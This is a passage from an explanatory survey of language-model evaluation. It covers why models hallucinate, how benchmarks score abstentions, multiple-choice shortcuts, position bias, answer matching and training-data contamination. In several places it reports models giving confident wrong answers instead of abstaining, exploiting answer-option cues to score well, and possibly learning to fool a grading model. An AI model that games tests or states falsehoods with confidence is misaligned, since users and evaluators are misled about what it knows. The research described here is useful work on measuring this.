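Here V is the number of valid statements, which for something like birthdays is far smaller than the number of errors. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the total the training text gives them. It is a weak measure of calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. Pretraining should make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

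The factor of two arises because errors make up only half the statements in the test. Suppose the model misjudges a fraction m of the plausible errors as valid. It gives each of them a probability above 1/E, and there are m × E of them, so it will write one of them more than m of the time. In the test, these mistakes add m/2 to the error rate. The model can also misjudge valid statements as errors by giving them too little probability. If δ is small, the model gives the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does. The valid ones among them can receive a total probability of at most V/E, and the rest goes to errors.

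So a model that cannot recognise false statements will also write them. In the extreme case, a model that does no better than a coin toss at judging whether a stated birthday is correct will get nearly every birthday it writes wrong.

Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from others. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the number of facts that appear exactly once in training. If the training text contains N statements, and s is the number of once-only facts divided by N, then with at least 99% probability

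error rate ≥ s − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose 20% of a hundred million birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If δ is negligible, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only ten thousand statements, the third term would be 0.90, making the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

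Facts seen only once matter, even though a model could remember them, because they indicate how many questions will be about facts the model has never seen, and those are the questions it gets wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population hasn't been seen yet. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to the minimum. When it answers a question about an unseen birthday, it picks a date at random and is right one time in 365. The upper bound on its errors includes a small deduction for these lucky answers.

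The theorem applies to an idealised case where there is one way to state each fact, the training text contains no mistakes, and users ask the same mix of questions that the text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

Errors can come from a model's limits as well as from missing facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from just the two before it. Such a model uses only "out of" to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence about a man. It must therefore get at least half of the continuations wrong when it chooses between "her mind" and "his mind". DeepSeek-V3 showed a milder limitation of this kind when it counted two or three D's in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

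This does not make false answers inevitable. A program that combined a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, and printed "I don't know" in response to everything else, would never make an error, though it would predict text very poorly. The theorem applies to models that predict text well, and developers train their models further after that stage. The theorem therefore does not explain why this later training has not taught them to abstain.

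### Ten benchmarks and how they treat abstentions

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are scored encourages models to guess. In mid-2025 they examined ten influential benchmarks: those on the HELM Capabilities and Open LLM leaderboards, plus SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software, a model that submits a useless fix gets the same zero as one that admits it couldn't find the problem.

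The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention may score only 3 or 4, the scores for responses that do not meaningfully help the user, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM has others on which "I don't know" is an acceptable answer or the right one. One of these includes a question in which a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the place where a bomb was planted, and the model has to say who probably planted it. But the ten matter more than their number suggests, because they include several that companies quote when they release a model.

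It is harder to show that this scoring causes models to guess. The argument depends on developers training or choosing models for high accuracy on such tests, and Kalai and colleagues present no experiment showing that models change when the scoring does. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though abstaining on half of SimpleQA's questions left it two points behind its predecessor, so a developer can decide that fewer errors are worth a lower score. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) but do set the wrong incentives.

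### Stating the penalty in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a test question that includes the scoring rule for correct answers, errors and abstentions. In the 2025 version, the tester adds a sentence to each question telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because an error loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. At t = 0 the score is ordinary accuracy, and the tester can tell the model to make its best guess.

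Negative marking for language models already existed, but Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty, as exam boards do. They also want established benchmarks to use negative marking, because a few specialised tests of hallucination can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. Stating the penalty also makes comparisons fairer. When the penalty is hidden, models can't adapt to it, so a harsh one favours cautious models and a mild one favours bold models. Stating it makes it possible for one model to be best at every threshold, by answering whenever its chance of being right is high enough.

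Ordinary users, however, don't state a penalty for errors when they ask a chatbot something like the dose of a medicine. An open rubric can test whether a model adjusts to a stated threshold, but not whether it chooses a sensible one when the user says nothing. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect the likely harm of an error, but they think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. The developer of a medical product could put a threshold in the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, although this would work only if the model followed it.

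### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on four leading models. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the models abstained more often as the threshold rose, as they should. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a program that always abstains, because they still answered too many questions wrong.

In November 2026, Moon ran a more detailed test on twelve much smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from four families of open models, each tested at three stages of its later training. The test used short factual questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. For 500 of them, Moon varied both the threshold and the wording of the prompt. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, while others added an instruction to reply with only the answer or with "I abstain". The table gives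 the average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the extra line greatly raised abstention, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less as the penalty for errors increased. The rise from 20% to 91% was mostly a response to the mention of abstaining, but a tester who saw only those two figures might conclude that the models had understood the penalty. Abstention also varied with other changes in wording. Two paraphrases of the rule, both with a threshold of 0.75, led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and permitting the model to abstain without giving a threshold led to 55%.

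Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should not answer the same question at a higher one, unless the threshold has changed its beliefs. The models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one of them on 40%.

The failure could have come from poor estimates of p or from not comparing p with t. To separate these, Moon showed each model one of its own answers with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But in the main test with the "I abstain" line, where they weren't given the probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only about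 three points.

The flat 91–93% would be reasonable if the models thought they had less than an even chance on nearly every question, since they should then abstain at all three thresholds. Moon accepts that this fits much of the pattern, but the models would have to be badly underconfident. When Moon estimated the chance of each answer being correct, 46% of the questions met the 0.5 threshold. The results are good evidence that a high abstention rate can be misleading. They are weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 do, because they come from small models and the four leading ones at least responded in the right direction.

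Training a model on the rule did not make it apply the rule reliably at new thresholds. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the twelve, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75, also new, it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

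### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can apply the rule in software instead of relying on the model to do it. The model always answers, a second step estimates the chance that the answer is correct, and the software withholds the answer if the estimate is below t. Raising t can then only reduce the number of answers released. The quality of the decisions depends on the estimates, which are discussed in "Confidence and internal states as evidence of knowledge".

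Terven and colleagues compared several versions of this with Qwen3-14B. The simplest has the model judge whether its own answer is true, then adjusts the resulting probability to fit past results. A better version trains a separate copy of the model to recognise correct answers. On TriviaQA, averaged over two thresholds, the trained selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. They also tried rewarding the model itself for good decisions about when to abstain, but found no consistent gains.

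The selector did not work well on different questions. On NQ-Open, another factual benchmark, it still improved on the simple filter but scored lower than always abstaining would have. Moon found something similar when he applied estimates adjusted on TriviaQA to questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the software let through 29% of the answers, and too many of them were wrong. The developer has to know how reliable the model is on the questions users will ask, which is usually what the test was supposed to establish.

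### How current models score when errors cost points

The most prominent benchmark that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and the grader would mark "25" as partially correct.

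The score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, so the penalty for an error is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero. According to the prompt, the model should answer only if it is confident, and abstaining is better than being wrong. The rubric is only partly open, because the prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty.

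When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only two others scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. The scores were low partly because Jackson and colleagues had tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

Scores then rose quickly. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a score of 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third with a score of 20 because it made more errors. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so later scores are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

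Those two numbers imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which leaves about 9% for abstentions and partially correct answers. So when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Most of its lead comes from knowing more. Under a penalty of 3, the same responses would score about 43, and under a penalty of 9, about −29, which is worse than abstaining on everything. But the model might well abstain more if it were told that each error loses nine points, so the last score may be unfair to it.

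People can reasonably disagree about which of these penalties is right, and the choice affects the rankings. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and 22% incorrectly. With a penalty of 1, Haiku ranks higher, scoring about −6 to GPT-5's −10. With a penalty below about 0.8, GPT-5 ranks higher. A programmer who can test a suggestion in seconds would probably prefer GPT-5, which is right more than twice as often. Someone who needs a legal deadline and can't check it might prefer Haiku, or might not want to use either model.

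Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, and in September MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, at 1%. A model can get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, and it can improve its accuracy by never declining, so neither figure means much without the other.

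## Multiple-choice questions that can be answered without the knowledge they test

The correction for guessing doesn't account for clues in the options, which often let a model guess much better than chance. Researchers call a clue a shortcut if a model can use it to predict the correct answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test.

### How options give the answer away

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a question that reads "The appropriate place to put this item is a recycling bin". The options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and left-over medicine, and the correct answer is the soda can. The other three are distractors, the term test designers use for wrong options that should look plausible.

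A model that doesn't know what belongs in a recycling bin can still get this question right in several ways. The phrase "this item" is singular, which counts against the plates. Length can also help, because question writers tend to word the correct option more carefully than the others, which often makes it longer. Implausible distractors are even easier to rule out. If one of the options had been "the moon", the question would in effect have had three options.

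The model could also notice that the soda can is the only option to do with drinks. Picking the odd one out worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question. The question asked for a good demonstration of an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). Gemini chose the car engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle.

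A cleverer method is to infer the missing question from the answer choices. If the choices are motor oil, styrofoam, medicine and a soda can, the question is probably about waste, because the first three need special disposal. The soda can then stands out as the one people recycle.

A model that can see the question can also answer by elimination. If asked which of four items goes in the bin, it may choose soda cans because it is confident that the other three don't, even if it is unsure about the cans.

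### Answering without the question

Choices-only accuracy is the score a model gets when it sees the options but not the question. If the options gave nothing away, this score would be close to chance. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) measured it for four open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model clearly beat a program that always picks the most common correct letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four options. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may be enough to tell them apart.

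The models had probably not memorised the answers. They did hardly any better than the program on questions with four identical or four blank options, where only memory could supply the right letter. They also seemed to compare the options with one another. On MMLU and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, they did worse when they had to judge each option separately.

The results of these experiments depend on which cues a model happens to use. To find out how often the options alone are enough to identify the answer, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without the question, then tested it on items it had not seen (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*).

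| Benchmark | Random guess | Trained model, options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |

These figures show what a model could exploit, though it may exploit less in practice. Without the special training, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the answer options.

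Stronger models do well without such training. All twelve models that Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested in 2025 scored well above chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The models did much better with the question on ARC and MMLU. But on SuperGPQA, three of them (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored about the same with or without it, unless they reasoned before answering.

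Reading tests have a similar weakness. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) removed the passages from RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but left the questions and options. The models kept 57% of their accuracy on average.

### Correcting for what the options reveal

If the options give answers away, a model gets more of the unknown questions right than the 1/C in the classical correction. Choices-only accuracy, c, is a better estimate of that share:

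k = (A − c) / (1 − c)

For the model that scores 70% on a four-option test, the classical correction gives an estimate that it knows 60% of the answers. If its choices-only accuracy is 40%, the new formula gives 0.30 divided by 0.60, or 50%. On a 100-question test, that means 20 of its 70 correct answers came from the options, twice as many as under the classical correction.

This assumes that knowing an answer and being able to pick it out from the options are independent, so that the model can get 40% of the questions right from the options alone both among those it knows and among those it doesn't. That is unlikely to be exactly true. Suppose the model can pick out 40 answers out of 100 from the options alone. If it also knows all 40, the options add no correct answers, and it knows all 70 that it got right. If it knows none of the 40, it knows only the other 30. Independence gives an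 estimate of 50, halfway between the two.

A tester with results for each question can avoid part of this assumption by dropping the questions that the model gets right from the options alone and computing accuracy on the rest. *BenchMarker* confirms an earlier finding that accuracy falls when testers do this. But the new accuracy applies only to the remaining questions, and it still includes some lucky guesses.

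The correction also depends heavily on c. For a model that scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, the known share is 67% if c is the 10% expected from random guessing, 61% if c is Qwen3-4B's 23% before training, and 49% if c is its 41% after training. Ideally, c would be measured on the model under test, but even then it wouldn't include any help that the options provide only in combination with the question, such as letting the model choose the least wrong one.

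### When inferring the question takes real knowledge

Subtracting everything a model can get from the options may be too harsh. To infer that the missing question is about recycling, a model has to know something about how people dispose of oil and medicine. To pick the soda can, it has to know that cans are recyclable, which is roughly what the question was testing.

Models seem to reason like this. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied 180 explanations that three models wrote while answering ARC questions from the options alone. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question was. The guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. The researchers could not rule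 out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

*BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the options alone and fail to recover the question. On TruthfulQA, this reduces the share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. This count may miss some shortcuts, because the models chose an answer before guessing the question. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, then use that choice to guess a question about recycling.

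Some evidence also suggests that models which can answer without seeing the question don't rely on this ability when they do see it. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes an experiment with pairs of questions that share the same options but have different answers. In one pair, the options include "the sun" and "rain", and the first question is what some aerosols block, while the second is what increases moisture. A model that ignores the question can get only one of the two right. None of the models in the experiment owed a high ranking to shortcuts in the options.

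So a model with a high choices-only score may still know the answers. But the score is a reason to doubt that the benchmark predicts how well the model will answer real users, because people who ask a chatbot where to put their rubbish don't give it four options, one of which is correct.

### How much the options help a model that sees the question

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much answer options help by giving 25 models the same questions with and without them. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher when they saw the options before they reasoned. Random guessing doesn't explain all of this gain, because most reasoning models still did better with options after the researchers raised the scores without options to include a one-in-four chance of guessing right on each missed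 question. Working out an approximate answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some small models did worse with options, apparently because the wrong options misled them.

Eltahir and colleagues tested how much models gain from choosing the least wrong option. Their method, answer pooling, combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asks the model to match each question with an option. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 entries. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it, but one that relied on eliminating three weak distractors now also has to rule out the answers to the other questions. The chance of guessing all five correctly falls from about one in a thousand to one in 1.9 million.

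All the models lost accuracy. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, the loss ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers filled the longer list with answers from unrelated passages, none of the text models fell below its multiple-choice score, so the list's length did not cause the loss.

Raman and colleagues found that the strongest models gained most from options, while Eltahir and colleagues found that the weakest did. The two results are compatible because the pooled options still include the correct answer, which a strong model may recognise among 20 options but be unable to produce unaided. The models in the pooling experiment also answered with little or no reasoning, so they had less chance to work backwards from the options.

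### Preferences for a letter or a position

Some models favour a particular letter or position regardless of the options' content. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that picked D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance. D was also the last option, so the count alone can't show whether the system preferred the letter or the position. Training can cause such preferences. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) found that models trained on two-option questions picked A and B too often on a ten-option test.

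If a four-option test spreads its correct answers evenly over the letters, a model that answers D whenever it is stuck will be right a quarter of the time on average, no better than random guessing. But favoring a letter can raise a model's score if that letter is correct more often than the others, which is a risk when models write the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tended to make A the correct answer, Gemini models tended to choose B or C, and nearly all models made D correct too rarely.

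Even a preference that doesn't affect the total score can decide individual answers. If a model would have answered wrongly with the options in another order, its correct answer was lucky. Testers can check for this by repeating each question with the options rotated until each one has appeared in every position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) warns that an overall bias score can hide differences in how models are biased. One model may change its answer often with only a slight lean towards A, while another changes it rarely but nearly always in favour of A, and both can get the same score.

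*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, separates the effect of position from that of content by hiding the question and putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy for each placement is the rate at which it picks that position. The four accuracies then add up to one, however biased the model is, and a sum well above one must come from the content. For Amazon's Nova Pro the sum was 1.085, which is not clearly different from chance. Shuffling the options removes the effect of position, but a model can still recognise a correct option from its wording.

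Stronger models seem to have less position bias. On video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found no measurable preference for the first option in GPT-5.6 Sol, although position bias in the strongest models had narrowed but not disappeared.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made 1,000 multiple-choice questions out of random words. Each question had four options, also random words, and one was marked correct at random. The questions test no knowledge, so a model should score about 25%. They tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, giving each model five worked examples before every question. Some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

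The examples largely explain the scores. Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the test question, so a model could succeed by copying the pattern. In its reasoning, gpt-oss openly referred to the examples. Qwen3-8B did not mention them but still consistently scored above 50%. Most real benchmarks don't contain such a regular pattern, so these scores are weak evidence of how much bias inflates ordinary results. They do show that a model can get a nearly perfect score on questions that test no knowledge.

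### The BenchMarker audit and earlier repairs

Teachers have long had rules for writing multiple-choice questions. The BenchMarker tool uses model judges to check benchmarks against 19 of these rules. It also looks for shortcuts and for questions that appear online. The best judge agreed with human labels on shortcuts 82% of the time.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues applied it to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. By its strict definition, between 4% and 23% of questions had shortcuts, and SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, had the highest share. These figures are rough, since HellaSwag's is 14% in the main audit and 31% in a later comparison. Writing errors were far more common. In seven of the benchmarks, at least nine in ten questions broke two or more writing rules, which education researchers consider unacceptable. The four benchmarks taken from student exams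 did much better, though more of their questions were online.

Removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models, but removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. Models scored lower on badly written questions, so these flaws probably hide knowledge more often than they exaggerate it.

Rewriting the distractors can remove shortcuts, as with the gas stove, but this is harder to do for a whole benchmark, and the audit found that earlier repairs had introduced new flaws. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, mostly with distractors written by a language model. This made the test harder, as intended, but the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much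 an element's atomic number changes, the correct answer is "zero", but the model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

GoldenSwag, a repaired version of HellaSwag, has fewer questions with several correct answers and fewer with options of unequal length, but more with grammatical mismatches. Chandak and colleagues' trained model also did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when it answered without seeing the question.

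The BenchMarker researchers also asked three models to rewrite TruthfulQA questions, telling them which errors to fix. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewrites contained a new error.

### "None of the above"

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" makes it harder to succeed by choosing the least wrong answer. *None of the Others* (2025) proposes a version of this to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. But if "none" were always correct, a model could learn to pick it. Raman and colleagues therefore included "none" in every question but made it correct in only a quarter of them, so always choosing it would score no better than chance. Most models scored 10 to 20 points lower than with ordinary options. DeepSeek-R1 70B chose "none" in only 58% of the cases where it was correct, although 85% of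 its "none" answers were right.

The substitution doesn't stop elimination altogether. Suppose a model knows only that Astrid Lindgren's books are European. If the options are Sweden, Peru, Thailand and "none of the above", it can't tell whether the answer is Sweden or "none". But if they are Kenya, Peru, Thailand and "none", it can rule out all three countries and earn the point by choosing "none", without knowing which country is right.

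Adding a "none of the above" option also makes models reject correct answers. Eltahir and colleagues tested this on QuALITY with 11 models. The models wrongly chose "none of the above" 9% to 27% of the time when the correct answer was present, and picked a wrong option 10% to 56% of the time when it was missing. The teachers' rules in BenchMarker advise against "none of the above" because it can mislead people.

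### Uniform labels and required explanations

Nowak and colleagues suggest putting the same dash in front of every option and having the model write out its answer in full. A second, small model then finds the option closest in meaning to that answer. On the nonsense questions, this lowered the models' median scores by 12.5 to 52 points, bringing several close to 25%, though others stayed around 50%. On five real benchmarks, accuracy varied only about a third as much when the correct answer changed position, but the improvement was uneven, with almost none on average on MMLU-Pro. The method needed about 3% more computing time.

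Removing the option labels can also strengthen a preference for the first position, as it did in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* when models wrote questions without labels. Replacing the labels with dashes doesn't change the options themselves, so a model can still pick out the soda can as the only drink.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber propose asking models to explain their choices. In their example, a model must choose what heat, light and sound are forms of. It picks "fuel", but its explanation correctly calls them forms of energy, which shows that it knows more than its choice suggests. In other cases, a poor explanation could reveal that a correct choice was lucky. They report no test results for this method, which would need a reliable way to grade explanations. A model can also give a good explanation that had nothing to do with its choice ("Correct final answers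 reached by faulty reasoning").

### Answer matching

The most thorough remedy is to remove the options. In answer matching, the model sees only the question and answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the one in the key. Matching an answer to a key is easier than judging correctness without one, because the second model doesn't need to be able to answer the question.

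Chandak and colleagues first tried this on MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers software can check exactly. They measured agreement with the software on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| How the answers were graded | Agreement with exact checking |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the key | 0.72 |
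| The model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result disagreed, the model had chosen the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it had no options to choose from.

Software can't check the answers to MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so people graded 800 responses on each. The best of the models that compared responses with the answer key agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. But the people also graded by comparing responses with the key, because few of them could have judged such specialised answers otherwise. The result shows that models can do this comparison well, but it does not show whether the key is right ("Wrong answer keys, unreliable graders and tests that miss what a model knows").

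Across 17 models, answer matching also cost no more in total than multiple choice, and with some matching models it cost less. Models write more when they are given options, because they tend to solve the problem first and then go through the options if their answer isn't among them. The extra cost of running the matching model is small by comparison.

Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points in the new format. The best model scored 60%, and several models changed places in the rankings. The effect was larger than BenchMarker found when it removed questions with shortcuts, perhaps because taking away the options also stops models from eliminating wrong answers or recognizing the right one.

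But many questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics, where answers are more often unique. They did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers given at once.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

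Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber think multiple choice is overused but worth keeping. They estimate that users asked the model to evaluate or compare given answers in at most 7% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations, whereas multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a large set of benchmarks. But some models do have to choose between answers, including those that grade other models or rank search results.

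Multiple-choice answers are also quick to grade exactly, while a score from a model judge may change with the judge, and a model can learn to write answers that the judge scores highly. Eltahir and colleagues' pooling method keeps this advantage because it reuses the existing options and answer keys. Raman and colleagues found another compromise, in which the model reasons before seeing the options, then picks one without further reasoning. Scores in this format remained a good guide to how well models answered without options.

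Educators also have a century of experience with the multiple-choice format. Frederick Kelly devised a multiple-choice reading test in Kansas in 1914, and the US Army was using the format to test recruits by 1917. Kelly later warned that such tests could reduce learning to a search for shortcuts. Since then, education researchers have worked out how to write good distractors, penalise guessing and find faulty questions. One of their methods, item response theory, uses many test-takers' results to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. If weak models get a question right more often than strong ones, the question is probably faulty.

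Chandak and colleagues want answer matching to replace multiple choice, but they suggest reporting both scores for now. A model that does very well only when another model grades it may have learned to fool the grader.

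## Answers remembered from training or looked up during the test

Without answer options, a model can't pick the least wrong one, but it may still remember the answer. Language models learn from text that includes many public benchmarks, and models that can search the web may find the answers during the test.

### When remembering an answer counts as knowing it

For a plain fact, remembering the answer is a way of knowing it. Suppose the training text included a quiz page that asked where Astrid Lindgren was born and gave the answer "Sweden". A model that learned from that page knows where she was born, just as a person who had read it would. But the total score can still mislead if the training text contained the whole quiz, because the model may know all hundred answers but far fewer of the other facts the quiz was supposed to represent.

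A reasoning problem is meant to test whether a model can work out the answer. For example, a test might ask what 12 notebooks cost at 13 kronor each to find out whether the model can multiply. If the model remembers "156" from the answer key, its answer is marked correct but is not evidence that it can multiply, though it may be able to.

Some tasks fall in between. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a bug fix that had to use a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software being fixed, had added this setting in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might remember this too, and it is useful knowledge, but recalling it is weak evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody has fixed yet.

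### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four forms: an exact copy of the question, a paraphrase, the document the question came from, and later discussion of the benchmark. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines how translation can hide a copy. Developers also train models on synthetic data (text written by other models), which can restate a test question without anyone intending it.

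In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA and 45% of those in MMLU online, but none of those in HellaSwag. Exam questions often turned up on flashcard and tutoring sites. A question being online doesn't prove that any particular model trained on it, and most developers don't publish their training data.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of the text from Olmo 3's first stage of training and all the data from later stages. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported scores on this benchmark and has since corrected the error.

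Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for semantic duplicates, training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. One problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data included a different program that does the same job. Every MBPP exercise had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

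Learning to flatten a list could be seen as simply learning to program. To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, though the model had trained on only one. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

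A general improvement in reasoning should have carried over to similar tests, but accuracy did not rise on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles. The model therefore seems to have learned something specific to MuSR. However, TrueDetective may have been too hard for an improvement to show, since Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it and guessing gives about 24%.

### Searching the training data for copies

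Developers usually look for contamination by searching for runs of consecutive words that a training document shares with a test question. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), for example, flags any document that shares a run of 13 words. This rule can flag a document that just happens to quote the same sentence as the question, and it misses reworded test questions. Developers also choose different run lengths, so their contamination rates can't be compared directly.

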